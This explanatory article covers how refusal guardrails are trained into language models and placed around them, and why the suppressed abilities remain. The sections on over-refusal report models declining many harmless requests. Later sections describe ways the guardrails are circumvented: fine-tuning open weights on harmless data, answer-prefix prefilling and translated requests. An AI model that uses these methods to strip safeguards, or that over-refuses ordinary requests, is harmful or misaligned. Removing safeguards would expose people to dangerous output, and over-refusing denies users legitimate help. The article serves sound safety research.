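# Refusal guardrails on AI models: how they suppress existing abilities, and why they can be removed or circumvented

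## What guardrails are and how they are added to a trained model

A guardrail on an AI model is anything a developer adds to keep users from getting output the developer does not want them to have. Some guardrails are part of the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests. Others are added around the model, either as written instructions that accompany every conversation or as separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them. Developers use guardrails to prevent, among other things, help with weapons and malicious software, sexual material involving children, and long passages of copyrighted books. Models have learned from so much text, or so many images, that they could often produce some of what they decline, and in those cases anyone who gets past the guardrail can use the ability.

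### What a base model learns

Developers first train a language model on web pages, books, computer code and other text. At each token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to raise the probability of the token that came next. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained in how to respond to users. Image generators go through a comparable stage with captioned pictures, learning to rebuild each picture from a version covered in noise.

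This procedure does not separate abilities the developer wants from abilities it would rather keep from users. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper requires some knowledge of chemistry, and much of that knowledge applies to both medicines and poisons. If a novel appears many times in the data, memorising passages from it lowers the prediction error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two milder examples. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but the code it writes should resemble that of the few good programmers. A model should also know about a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its answers about it. In both cases, the developer needs the model to have the knowledge but wants to control when the model uses it.

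Later training usually makes models much less likely to comply with hostile requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared base models with the finished versions that their developers had taught to converse. On a multilingual set of hostile requests, attacks succeeded against the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1 in 19.8% of cases and against the finished version in 0.8%. For Apertus, a Swiss model, the figures were 12.2% and 0.7%. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was an exception. Attacks succeeded against it in only 1.5% of cases, and it refused 27.9% of the requests in a separate harmless set, which is surprising for a model not yet trained to refuse. A likely reason is that newer training data already contain many conversations with earlier chat models, including refusals, though the figures are not enough to confirm this. A base model may also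 fail to give a harmful answer because it continues the text in some other direction.

### Three reasons for a missing output

So a user who asks for something and does not get it has learned rather little. The model may be unable to produce it. It may be able to, and decline because its developer trained it to. Or it may produce the output, and a filter, a separate program that checks requests or outputs, blocks it on the way out. (Some filters act on the request instead, in which case the model never starts on an answer.)

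Refusal and inability look much alike to the user. The wording of the reply is a poor guide, since "I can't help with that" is itself a trained output and may appear whether or not the model could have helped. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model should set aside an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking rule, and separately should say explicitly when an instruction is beyond its capabilities. A given model may not report the right reason.

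How far the protection reaches depends on why the model doesn't answer a harmful request. If it lacks the necessary skill, nobody can get the answer from it until someone teaches it that skill. If it was trained to refuse, the protection lasts only as long as that training remains effective. If a filter blocks the answer, the protection covers only people whose requests and answers have to pass through the filter.

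Developers distinguish refusal from inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model under two names. Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. When Fable withholds an answer that Mythos would give, the model still has the ability to give it. For one of the tests in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, on planning and running a covert influence campaign in simulation, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. That variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. A version that refused the task would have scored low regardless of its skill. People without access to such variants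 need other ways to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is withholding it, and many experiments now address this.

### From a written policy to examples

Adding a guardrail starts with a policy. OpenAI sorts its rules by who may override them. Root rules are mostly prohibitions concerning catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law, and no message to the model can override them. Only OpenAI can change system rules, for example according to the user's age. Below these are defaults that app builders (businesses and programmers who build products on the model) can change, defaults that users can change, and guidelines that a request can override implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier edition of these rules, states that OpenAI aims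 to cover every reason the models should refuse.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, and app builders and users direct the model within them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. Such a policy describes how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI conceded in the 2025 edition that its models did not yet fully match it.

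Next the developer needs example requests, each with an answer that follows the policy and often one that breaks it. Harmful requests are hard to collect in bulk, partly because language models refuse to write or translate them. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the harmful words from a request and translating the harmless template that remained. They then filled the gaps in the template once with harmful terms and once with innocent ones. This produced pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer.

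Refusals made up only a small part of their safety training mix. Of about 2.26 million examples, some 208,000 trained the model to refuse, and these carried 10.5% of the weight in training. About 201,000 more trained it to answer harmless requests, many of them matched to the harmful ones. The remaining 73.5% of the weight went to ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, which can prevent a loss of general knowledge. When the team trained the Apertus base model on the safety examples alone, its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, fell from 60.1 to 52.6. With the ordinary instructions mixed in, it scored 59.1. Llama-3.1 did not show this loss. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), an experiment on how different training methods shape refusal, used a simpler mix of 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.

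### Training on example answers

Further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples goes by the name of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests is safety training. The plainest form has the model imitate the good answers. A loss is a number that training tries to make small, and for imitation it is

$$
L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]
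$$

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, $\theta$ for the model's weights, and $D$ for the set of examples. Each example has a request $x$ and a model answer $y$, which is $|y|$ tokens long; $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to $y_t$ given the request and the preceding tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples. The logarithm is natural, so a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11.

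This is the base model's training objective, except that the sum covers only the answer's tokens, conditioned on the request. For a harmful request, the answer $y$ is a refusal, and training makes its tokens more probable. The formula has no term for the harmful answer or for what the model has learned about the subject. The harmful answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so raising the refusal's probability lowers that of the alternatives.

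Work by Neuwinger and colleagues suggests that a model learns something between a general rule and a list from such examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on examples in 43 languages besides English, then on preferences, which is the next step in training. They also tested it in 16 languages that were not part of that training. Unsafe answers to translated harmful requests fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained languages and from 11.0% to 2.3% in the others, so most of the effect carried over. But refusals taught mainly in English can leave wide gaps. Olmo-3.1-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests in English, but when the team translated and varied the same requests, it gave unsafe answers in 13.7% of cases on average.

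### Training on preferences between pairs

Imitation shows a model what to do and never what to avoid. Preference training uses pairs, in which one answer to a request is better than the other. In the older recipe, which OpenAI's InstructGPT made well known in 2022, people compared pairs of answers, the developer trained a second model to predict their judgments as a score, or reward, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards high scores. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly affect the result. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to do without it. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, has the loss

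$$
L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
$$

Each item in $D$ is now a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was before this step. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to move further from the reference for the same drop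 in loss.

For one harmful request, $y_w$ might be a refusal to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.10, and $y_l$ a harmful answer to which it gives 0.40. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny, but the loss depends only on the ratios. This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the value in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which applied DPO to a Google model with 443 to 465 safety pairs. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$.

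Now suppose that training raises the probability of the refusal to 0.60 and lowers that of the harmful answer to 0.05. The ratios become 6 and 0.125, with logarithms of 1.792 and −2.079. Their difference is 3.871, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.387. Since $\sigma(0.387)$ is 0.596, the loss is now $-\log 0.596 = 0.518$. In the gradient, which the training program uses to change the weights, each pair counts in proportion to $\sigma$ of the same scaled difference with its sign reversed. That factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.404, so the next correction is weaker. The better the model separates the two answers, the less this pair changes it, regardless of how much probability the harmful answer still has, which is 0.05 in this example.

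The derivation of DPO makes the same point more generally. Rafailov and colleagues start from the older objective, which is to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ while staying close to the reference model. The best possible solution to that problem is

$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}
$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. A standard model of human choice makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss. The equation describes a reweighting. The ideal model takes each answer the reference could already give and multiplies its probability by a factor. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that earns one unit less reward loses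 probability, relative to its rival, by a factor of about 22,000. That is a lot, and it is not zero. As long as the rewards are finite, no answer that the old model could produce disappears altogether.

Neither loss requires the model to lose a given ability. A real model may still lose it, because changing the weights can have side effects that the formula does not describe.

The source of the pairs affects how the trained model behaves. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of building a small language model, compares refusals written by people with refusals written by the model itself. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training towards them made it refuse more often in general and lose other skills. The developer therefore instructed the model to write its own refusals and used those as the preferred answers. Neuwinger and colleagues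 also built their 58,272 pairs from their model's own answers. Only about 5,100 of these pairs taught refusal, and the other 91% or so taught the model to answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* also tested a variant of preference training that uses examples in which the model writes out its reasoning before it decides whether to refuse.

### Standing instructions and filters

The remaining guardrails do not change the model's weights. One is a standing instruction, or system message, which is text that the developer or an app builder places before the user's words in every conversation. It can restrict an app to cooking questions or require the model to be more careful with teenagers. OpenAI may add such messages to conversations in an app builder's product, and the app builder may not know about them. A standing instruction works only because training has taught the model to prioritize it over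 the user's words, so it is no more reliable than that training.

A filter works whether or not the model itself would refuse. It is usually a smaller model that only scores how likely text is to break the policy, and it blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer sets. Filters can block requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, including answers that a trained refusal failed to prevent. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Anthropic, which calls its filters classifiers, chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, and accepted that the classifiers would still block some benign or borderline uses. They triggered by mistake less often than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch.

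### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. A guardrail meant to stop people with harmful aims can also block a nurse who asks which two drugs are dangerous together, or a novelist writing about a poisoning. Neuwinger and colleagues measured both over-refusal and the opposite error, answering a harmful request. They used harmful requests from two public collections, HarmBench and WildGuard, and harmless counterparts made from the same templates. The harmful requests behind these figures are translations, and all figures are percentages.

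| Model | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, WildGuard | Harmless requests refused, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave an unsafe answer, but it refused between a third and a half of the harmless requests. Qwen3.5 was as safe and refused far fewer harmless requests, so caution alone does not explain the difference. The over-refusal figures are probably somewhat too high for every model, because safety experts fluent in the languages checked a sample of the prompts and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. They often disagreed because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful to them.

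The choice of test matters at least as much. The finished Apertus model refused 82.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 8.0% of those in XSTest. A single over-refusal rate is therefore almost useless to a buyer who doesn't know which prompts were used.

Matched pairs seem to help, because a model that has to answer one request and refuse a very similar one cannot rely on alarming words. After fine-tuning on the template data and then DPO, the finished Apertus model's unsafe answers to non-English HarmBench requests fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and its refusals of harmless English requests fell from 20.8% to 6.2%. But the same training can easily make a well-balanced model worse, as it did with Llama-3.1, whose refusals on OR-Bench rose from 4.6% to 24.8%.

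Filters add errors of their own, because they can block a harmless request that the model would have answered. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused benign requests, but that the company was still working to reduce false alarms from the classifiers around the model.

### Who can switch off which guardrail

A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, runs on its developer's servers, and people can reach it only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Every model in the table above is open-weight, including GPT-OSS. The same guardrails offer very different protection in the two settings. The text below covers switches that a person has legitimate access to, and does not cover attempts to trick a model with clever wording.

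| Guardrail | User of a hosted model | App builder on a hosted model | Holder of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults of tone and content | Can change many by asking | Can change most | Can change all |
| App builder's standing instructions | Cannot remove | Writes them | Can leave them out |
| Developer's fixed rules, trained into the weights | Cannot remove | Cannot remove | Can weaken or remove by altering the weights |
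| Developer's filters | Cannot remove | Cannot remove without the developer's consent | Can leave them out |

The developer of a hosted model controls the important guardrails and can give selected users control over some of them, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs the whole system, so filters and standing instructions are in place only if that person installs them. Of the guardrails in this section, only the trained refusal is included in the downloaded file, and the same kind of training that put it into the weights can remove it.

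Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them as a service. For these customers the model is in effect hosted, and that company controls the guardrails, whatever the original developer intended. If someone finds a gap in the guardrails, the developer of a hosted model can tighten a filter for every user at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version, but that doesn't change the copies already on other people's machines.

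## Checking whether training removed an ability or only hid it

The usual training losses neither require a model to forget an ability nor prevent it from forgetting, so only experiments can show whether a model that refuses a request still has the ability to fulfill it. The leading hypothesis is that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing ability in place and adds a wrapper, a small learned change that alters how the ability shows in the output.

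### What counts as an ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested this hypothesis on small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They needed a definition of an ability that does not depend on the model's answers, since a wrapper changes those. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear readout is a simple formula, fitted afterwards by researchers, that multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Jain and colleagues split each input $x$ into a part that names the task and a part $x_d$ that holds the data. A model $M$ with $L$ layers has the ability to compute a function $f$ on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set,

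$$
\text{Read}_\ell(M(x)) = f(x_d) \quad \text{for some layer } \ell \le L
$$

where $\text{Read}_\ell$ is a linear readout at layer $\ell$. In other words, the right answer must be available somewhere inside the model, whatever the model finally writes. The set of inputs matters too. An 8-bit adder can add, but only numbers that fit into 8 bits. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised and do not expect every ability of a real language model to fit it.

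A wrapper is then a second function $g$ applied to the result of the first, so the fine-tuned model computes $g \circ f$, or $g(f(x))$. Suppose a model counts the a's in a string. Its developer fine-tunes it to count b's, but every training string has exactly two more b's than a's. The model could learn to count b's, or it could make the much smaller change of adding two to its old count. In the second case, $f(x)$ is the number of a's and $g(n) = n + 2$.

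Suppose it learns to add two. Given a string with three a's and five b's, it answers five, which is correct. Given three of each, it still answers five, although the right answer is now three. A developer who tested it only on strings like the training strings would conclude that it had swapped one ability for another. In fact it still counts a's and has never learned to count b's. (Two is only an example. In their main experiments, Jain and colleagues used an offset of one.)

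### Compiled programs, artificial grammars and children's stories

The team built the ability into its simplest models by hand, using Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a model's weights. They therefore knew exactly how the model counted a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's on strings where the two counts differed by a fixed amount. At a low learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the model still based its answer on the number of a's. Setting a single weight to zero could raise its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60%.

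A compiled program is tidier than anything a model learns from data, so the team also trained models of about 3 million weights on sequences of letters generated by the rules of an artificial grammar. These models learned five tasks, such as counting a letter or finding its position. The team set the share of a task's training examples that concerned the letter b to 0.1%, 10% or 30%, then fine-tuned the models to count only b's.

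Models that had rarely encountered b before fine-tuning did well only on strings with the offset. Readouts could usually still recover the number of a's from their layers. At the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons (the units that produce the activations) restored the old counting ability and worsened performance on the new task.

The team also retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task, counting a's. Models that had often seen b before fine-tuning could count a's again after 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely seen it took about 3,000. A model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. The slowest fine-tuned models therefore needed only about a third fewer steps than a model that had never had the ability.

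In a variant closer to safety training, the team trained a model to give a wrong answer, the number of b's, whenever the input asked for the number of a's. Retraining restored the right answers about as quickly as before, and the team could still recover the count of a's with readouts. In another variant, several different codes stood for the same counting task, and the team fine-tuned the model with only one of them. The model still counted a's perfectly when given the other codes, provided b had appeared often enough in its original training. So a wrapper may cover only some of the ways to ask for the same thing.

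The last check used models with 91 million weights that wrote short children's stories with requested features, such as dialogue or a twist. The team fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists, then retrained them on stories that all had twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist during retraining, for models fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates.

| How the model lost its twists | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
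|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Same, with requests for a twist attached to twist-free stories | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Same, with the twist label moved to stories with foreshadowing | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Never saw a twist in its main training | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Leaving twists out of the fine-tuning data barely hid the ability. The fairest comparison is between the second row and the last, which both start at 12%. After 300 steps, the model that had once written twists reached 69%, and the one that never had reached 44%. These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on very few stories, and the classifier that detected the twists was right 92% of the time. The prediction error on twist stories is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models,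 and the error of the model that had never seen a twist did not get as low.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

A successful readout proves that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A flexible readout can work out the answer by itself from unrelated signals. To account for this, researchers can fit the same kind of readout to random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a readout scores 90% on real labels and 60% on random ones, only the 30-point difference counts as evidence. A developer cannot use a failed readout to certify that an ability is gone, because the model may store the information in a form that a linear formula cannot extract.

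Readouts may also measure a related ability instead of the one in question. In the story models, they detected whether a story contained a twist, which is easier than writing one. The same problem applies to tests for dangerous knowledge, because a model can recognise that a question is about nerve agents without knowing how to make them.

Deleting units gives causal evidence. Setting a dozen neurons to zero cannot teach a model to count, so if its old ability to count returns, most of the mechanism for it must have survived training. A deletion that has no effect is much weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that large models often process the same information in several places, so the deleted part may still have been in use.

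Trying to revive the ability is the most important test for security, because it is close to what someone with the weights would do. The test needs a comparable model that never had the ability as a control. Without one, quick relearning may only mean that the task is easy to learn. A failed attempt doesn't prove the ability is gone, since a more patient or better-funded one might succeed.

### Safety training in real language models

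These results may not carry over to current language models, which have billions of weights, while the grammar models had about 3 million. Counting has one right answer, whereas explaining a chemical procedure draws on many facts and skills, some of which might fade while others stay. Jain and colleagues also deliberately planted an easy shortcut in their fine-tuning data. That may make their models more like safety-trained models, though, because a model can also learn to refuse through a small change, since it only has to recognise a type of request and begin its answer differently.

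*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) examined the weight changes directly, in models trained on artificial grammars with some inputs marked unsafe. Safety training changed the weights mainly along output directions that the earlier weights had not used. The change affected unsafe inputs most, and disguised versions of them less. Safety training therefore seems to have left the old computation in place and added a wrapper that does not always trigger.

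The best evidence from real language models comes from fine-tuning on harmless data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until the models answered none of the harmful requests in a test set. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, after which the models gave unsafe answers to between 59.6% and 85.7% of the harmful requests. The 100 harmless examples cannot have taught the models the content of those unsafe answers, so the models must have been able to produce them all along.

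However, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, decided only whether an answer was unsafe, and muddled or mistaken instructions can be unsafe too. The result therefore shows that the models complied again, but it is weaker evidence of how good their answers were. Tasks with a checkable right answer allow a stricter test. For example, researchers can compare how much of a copyrighted book a base model, its finished version and a retuned version can reproduce.

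### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Companies often fine-tune models, for example to answer medical questions or to write in a house style. Most don't want to weaken the model's refusals, but fine-tuning can do so anyway. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations. Safety training may affect only the first few tokens of an answer, or only a small share of the weights. The weights may tend to return to where the far larger main training left them. The new examples may resemble the safety examples too closely, or the best weights for the new task may lie outside the region in which the model refuses. Changing the weights does not seem to be enough by itself to weaken refusals. According to research summarised in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), small random changes leave refusals intact, while fine-tuning moves the weights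 out of the safe region.

Another popular explanation is that a few of the harmless examples push the weights in much the same direction as harmful training would. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking harmless examples by how closely they resembled harmful training in this way, then fine-tuning Llama on the 100 that resembled it least. The model still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. With a second ranking method, one version of the model did slightly worse after training on the selected examples than on random ones. Choosing data carefully can therefore reduce the damage but does not prevent it.

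Guo and colleagues propose instead that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer controls the answer. To check, they translated the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant openings rose earlier and ended higher. One likely reason is that every example in the new data showed a request followed by a helpful answer.

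They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the only step after the final layer is converting activations into word scores, so the copy carries over nearly the whole result. Copying earlier layers had a smaller effect, which is more informative because it means the fine-tuned model's later layers turned even the safe model's activations into compliance.

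Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. The ability to refuse therefore seems to have survived the fine-tuning, much like the abilities it was meant to hide. By the standard of Jain and colleagues, this evidence lacks a control, because the main results do not show how ten examples would affect a model that had never learned to refuse. Guo and colleagues also found that unsafe answers became much rarer when they made each answer start with an apology. This is weaker evidence, since almost any language model is likely to continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal.

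*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) describes three changes during fine-tuning that involve a few directions in the model's activations associated with refusing. Activations on harmful requests line up less well with these directions, the directions themselves shift, and a growing share of the training's push falls along them. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B, that share rose from 12% to 46%, while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%.

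Two measurements can rise together during training without one causing the other, so an intervention is more useful evidence. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri added a penalty for changes along the refusal directions. A moderate penalty reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 12%, and a strong one reduced it to 7%. The score on the new task fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and 74.9% respectively. Much of their analysis uses fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which differs from accidental loss of refusal. But they also fine-tuned Llama on mathematics problems alone, after which 34% to 39% of attacks succeeded without the penalty and 3.5% to 5% succeeded with it.

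Their figures also hint that the model still recognizes harmful requests. After the mathematics training, Llama refused 64% of the requests in one test set, yet its responses averaged 0.93 out of 1 for showing awareness that the request was harmful. Even if every refusal scored 1, the responses that complied must have averaged at least 0.8.

A more mathematical account concerns the path that the weights take. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that safe behaviour is very sensitive to changes along a few directions in the weights and barely sensitive to the rest. Harmless training may at first move the weights in a direction that avoids the sensitive ones. But its path curves, and it can curve towards them. Let $d(t)$ be the distance moved along the sensitive directions after training time $t$, scaled by how sensitive they are, and let $\gamma$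 measure how strongly the path bends towards them. Early in training, and ignoring small terms,

$$
d(t) \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}\,t^2, \qquad \text{damage} \ge \frac{1}{2}\,d(t)^2 \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{8}\,t^4
$$

Doubling the training time then multiplies this minimum damage by 16. If training moved in the sensitive directions from the start, $d$ would grow in proportion to $t$, and doubling the time would multiply the damage by four. This fourth-power growth could explain why refusals seem to persist for a while and then fail suddenly. It would also explain why a developer who checks only the first direction of training is falsely reassured.

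The experiments support only part of this theory. In models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights, Springer and colleagues confirmed that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also scored how much the changed weights overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the weights, this score mostly separated damaging data from harmless data. It did not clearly do so with LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. The tests did not measure how fast the damage grows, so fourth-power growth remains a prediction.

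The accounts also disagree in places. Springer and colleagues describe the safety-trained model's safe behaviour as highly sensitive. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive to changes in most layers, and that sensitivity rose again only after harmless fine-tuning, increasing elevenfold in the last layer. Part of that rise may have occurred because the model refused less, since their measure is close to zero whenever the model is almost certain to refuse. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found the largest changes in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, while Guo and colleagues found them in the last layers of the same model. The two studies measured different things under different training methods, but the mismatch suggests that nobody can yet identify a single part of the model to protect. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that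 freezing the weights that seem to matter most for safety does not keep a model safe during fine-tuning.

### When later training erases or creates an ability

Fine-tuning does not always leave the old ability intact. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a compiled model at a learning rate 100 times their low setting, they damaged its ability to count a's, and retraining did not revive it. At an intermediate rate, and without a fixed offset to exploit, the model learned a new ability, looking at the b's, but the team could still revive the old one. Their general conclusion covers fine-tuning at learning rates often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in the main training, so it provides little evidence about longer or more forceful training.

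Real models can also lose a great deal. After Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights on 5,000 harmless examples, its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%. Each question has four choices, so guessing would give 25%. When they used LoRA instead, the score fell only to 65.3%. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had learned. That is plausible, but the model might still hold much of the knowledge and fail to give its answers in the form the test expects. A revival experiment could distinguish between these explanations.

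A model can also lose an ability unintentionally during training. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on artificial data in which a model became able to learn a task from examples in its input, then lost this ability as training continued, even though its prediction error was still falling.

Fine-tuning can also create abilities. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, the story model whose main training included no twists wrote one in 81% of its stories, about as often as the models that had once been able to write twists. It took longer to reach that rate, but twists are simple to learn and the team had plenty of examples.

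## Locating refusal inside the model

Most of what a model can do seems to survive safety training, so its refusals must come from a fairly small change. Researchers have found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a model's answers, and that a single direction in its activations, out of thousands of possible ones, largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request.

### The first few words of an answer

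Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. For each of 330 harmful instructions they obtained a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then ran both models over these answers, one token at a time, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure, known as KL divergence, is

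$$
D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}
$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over every token that could come next. $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities from the safety-trained model and the base model. If the two models agree, $D_k$ is zero.

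Suppose only two tokens can start an answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful reply. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, and the safety-trained model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence is then $0.98 \log 9.8 + 0.02 \log 0.022 = 2.16$. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the base model might give two continuations probabilities of 0.50 each, and the safety-trained model might give them 0.60 and 0.40. The divergence there is 0.02.

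Both families of real models showed this pattern, with much higher divergence at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The models' refusals also tended to open with the same few words. Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The opening turned out to do much of the work by itself. When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot" and continue on their own, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. So even a base model rarely goes on to help after such an opening. (With "I apologize" alone, about 14% of the answers were still harmful.)

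When its answer began with the first five tokens of a harmful response, the safety-trained Llama-2 went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With the first forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose how its answers begin, and Anthropic also let Claude users do this in 2024.

### Why the change stays near the start

A model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer $h$ is a product:

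$$
\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)
$$

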